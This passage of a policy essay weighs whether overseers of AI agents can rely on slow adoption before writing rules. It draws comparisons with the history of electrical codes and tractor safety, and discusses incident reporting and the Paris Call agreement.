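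Incident reporting is the newest arrangement. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for OpenAI's staff to report safety problems internally, with the company deciding what to publish. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement has no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

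None of these arrangements covers how a customer uses a rented agent, including the instructions, connections and permissions the customer gives it. For electricity, Merrill's laboratory tested the products, and the National Electrical Code separately governed how electricians installed them. A well-tested lamp could still start a fire if the wiring was bad. Similarly, a well-tested model can do damage if a customer gives it access to a payroll system it doesn't need.

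### Should overseers count on slow adoption?

The best argument for waiting to write rules is that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Hospitals and courts would then adopt agents after software companies had found many of the faults. Waiting could also keep overseers from writing rules for the wrong problem. The people who met to write the electrical code in 1896 worried about this. Earley quotes their minutes, which described the rules of London's Board of Trade as so conservative that they would "stagnate the whole business".

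The time available to write rules depends on which kind of AI use one counts. At the recent slope of about 0.5 a year, the share of American firms using AI in any way would rise from a quarter to half in a little over two years. The National Electrical Code took 16 years from the first insurers' rules, so two years would be enough only for a law as quick as Nebraska's. Last winter, under 2 percent of firms had handed AI more than a few tasks. At the same slope, that share would take about eight years to reach half, but nobody has measured the slope for that kind of use.

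The argument has weak points. Average adoption is a poor guide to the places where agents spread fastest, including the AI laboratories. Google's programmers switched almost completely to AI within months, which left almost no time to observe what went wrong while adoption was partial. Australia's health portal was exposed to an agent regardless of the rate of adoption there. Adoption could also speed up if agents help other firms adopt them.

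Slow adoption also does little good if overseers don't use the time. American officials and engineers had sixty years to deal with tractor rollovers, and for about the last twenty they had a working protective frame. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect slow change but don't recommend waiting. They call society's resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

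Slow adoption therefore protects best against mistakes that stay inside one firm, such as an agent with too much access to an insurer's payment system, because other insurers can learn from that case before they connect agents to their own. It protects much less against a fault in a model that thousands of firms already rent, since even a small share of firms is enough to spread the damage widely. For those faults, the important delay is between the first error and the day somebody who can withdraw the model hears of it. In the Australian case, the government first heard of the problem after about three months.
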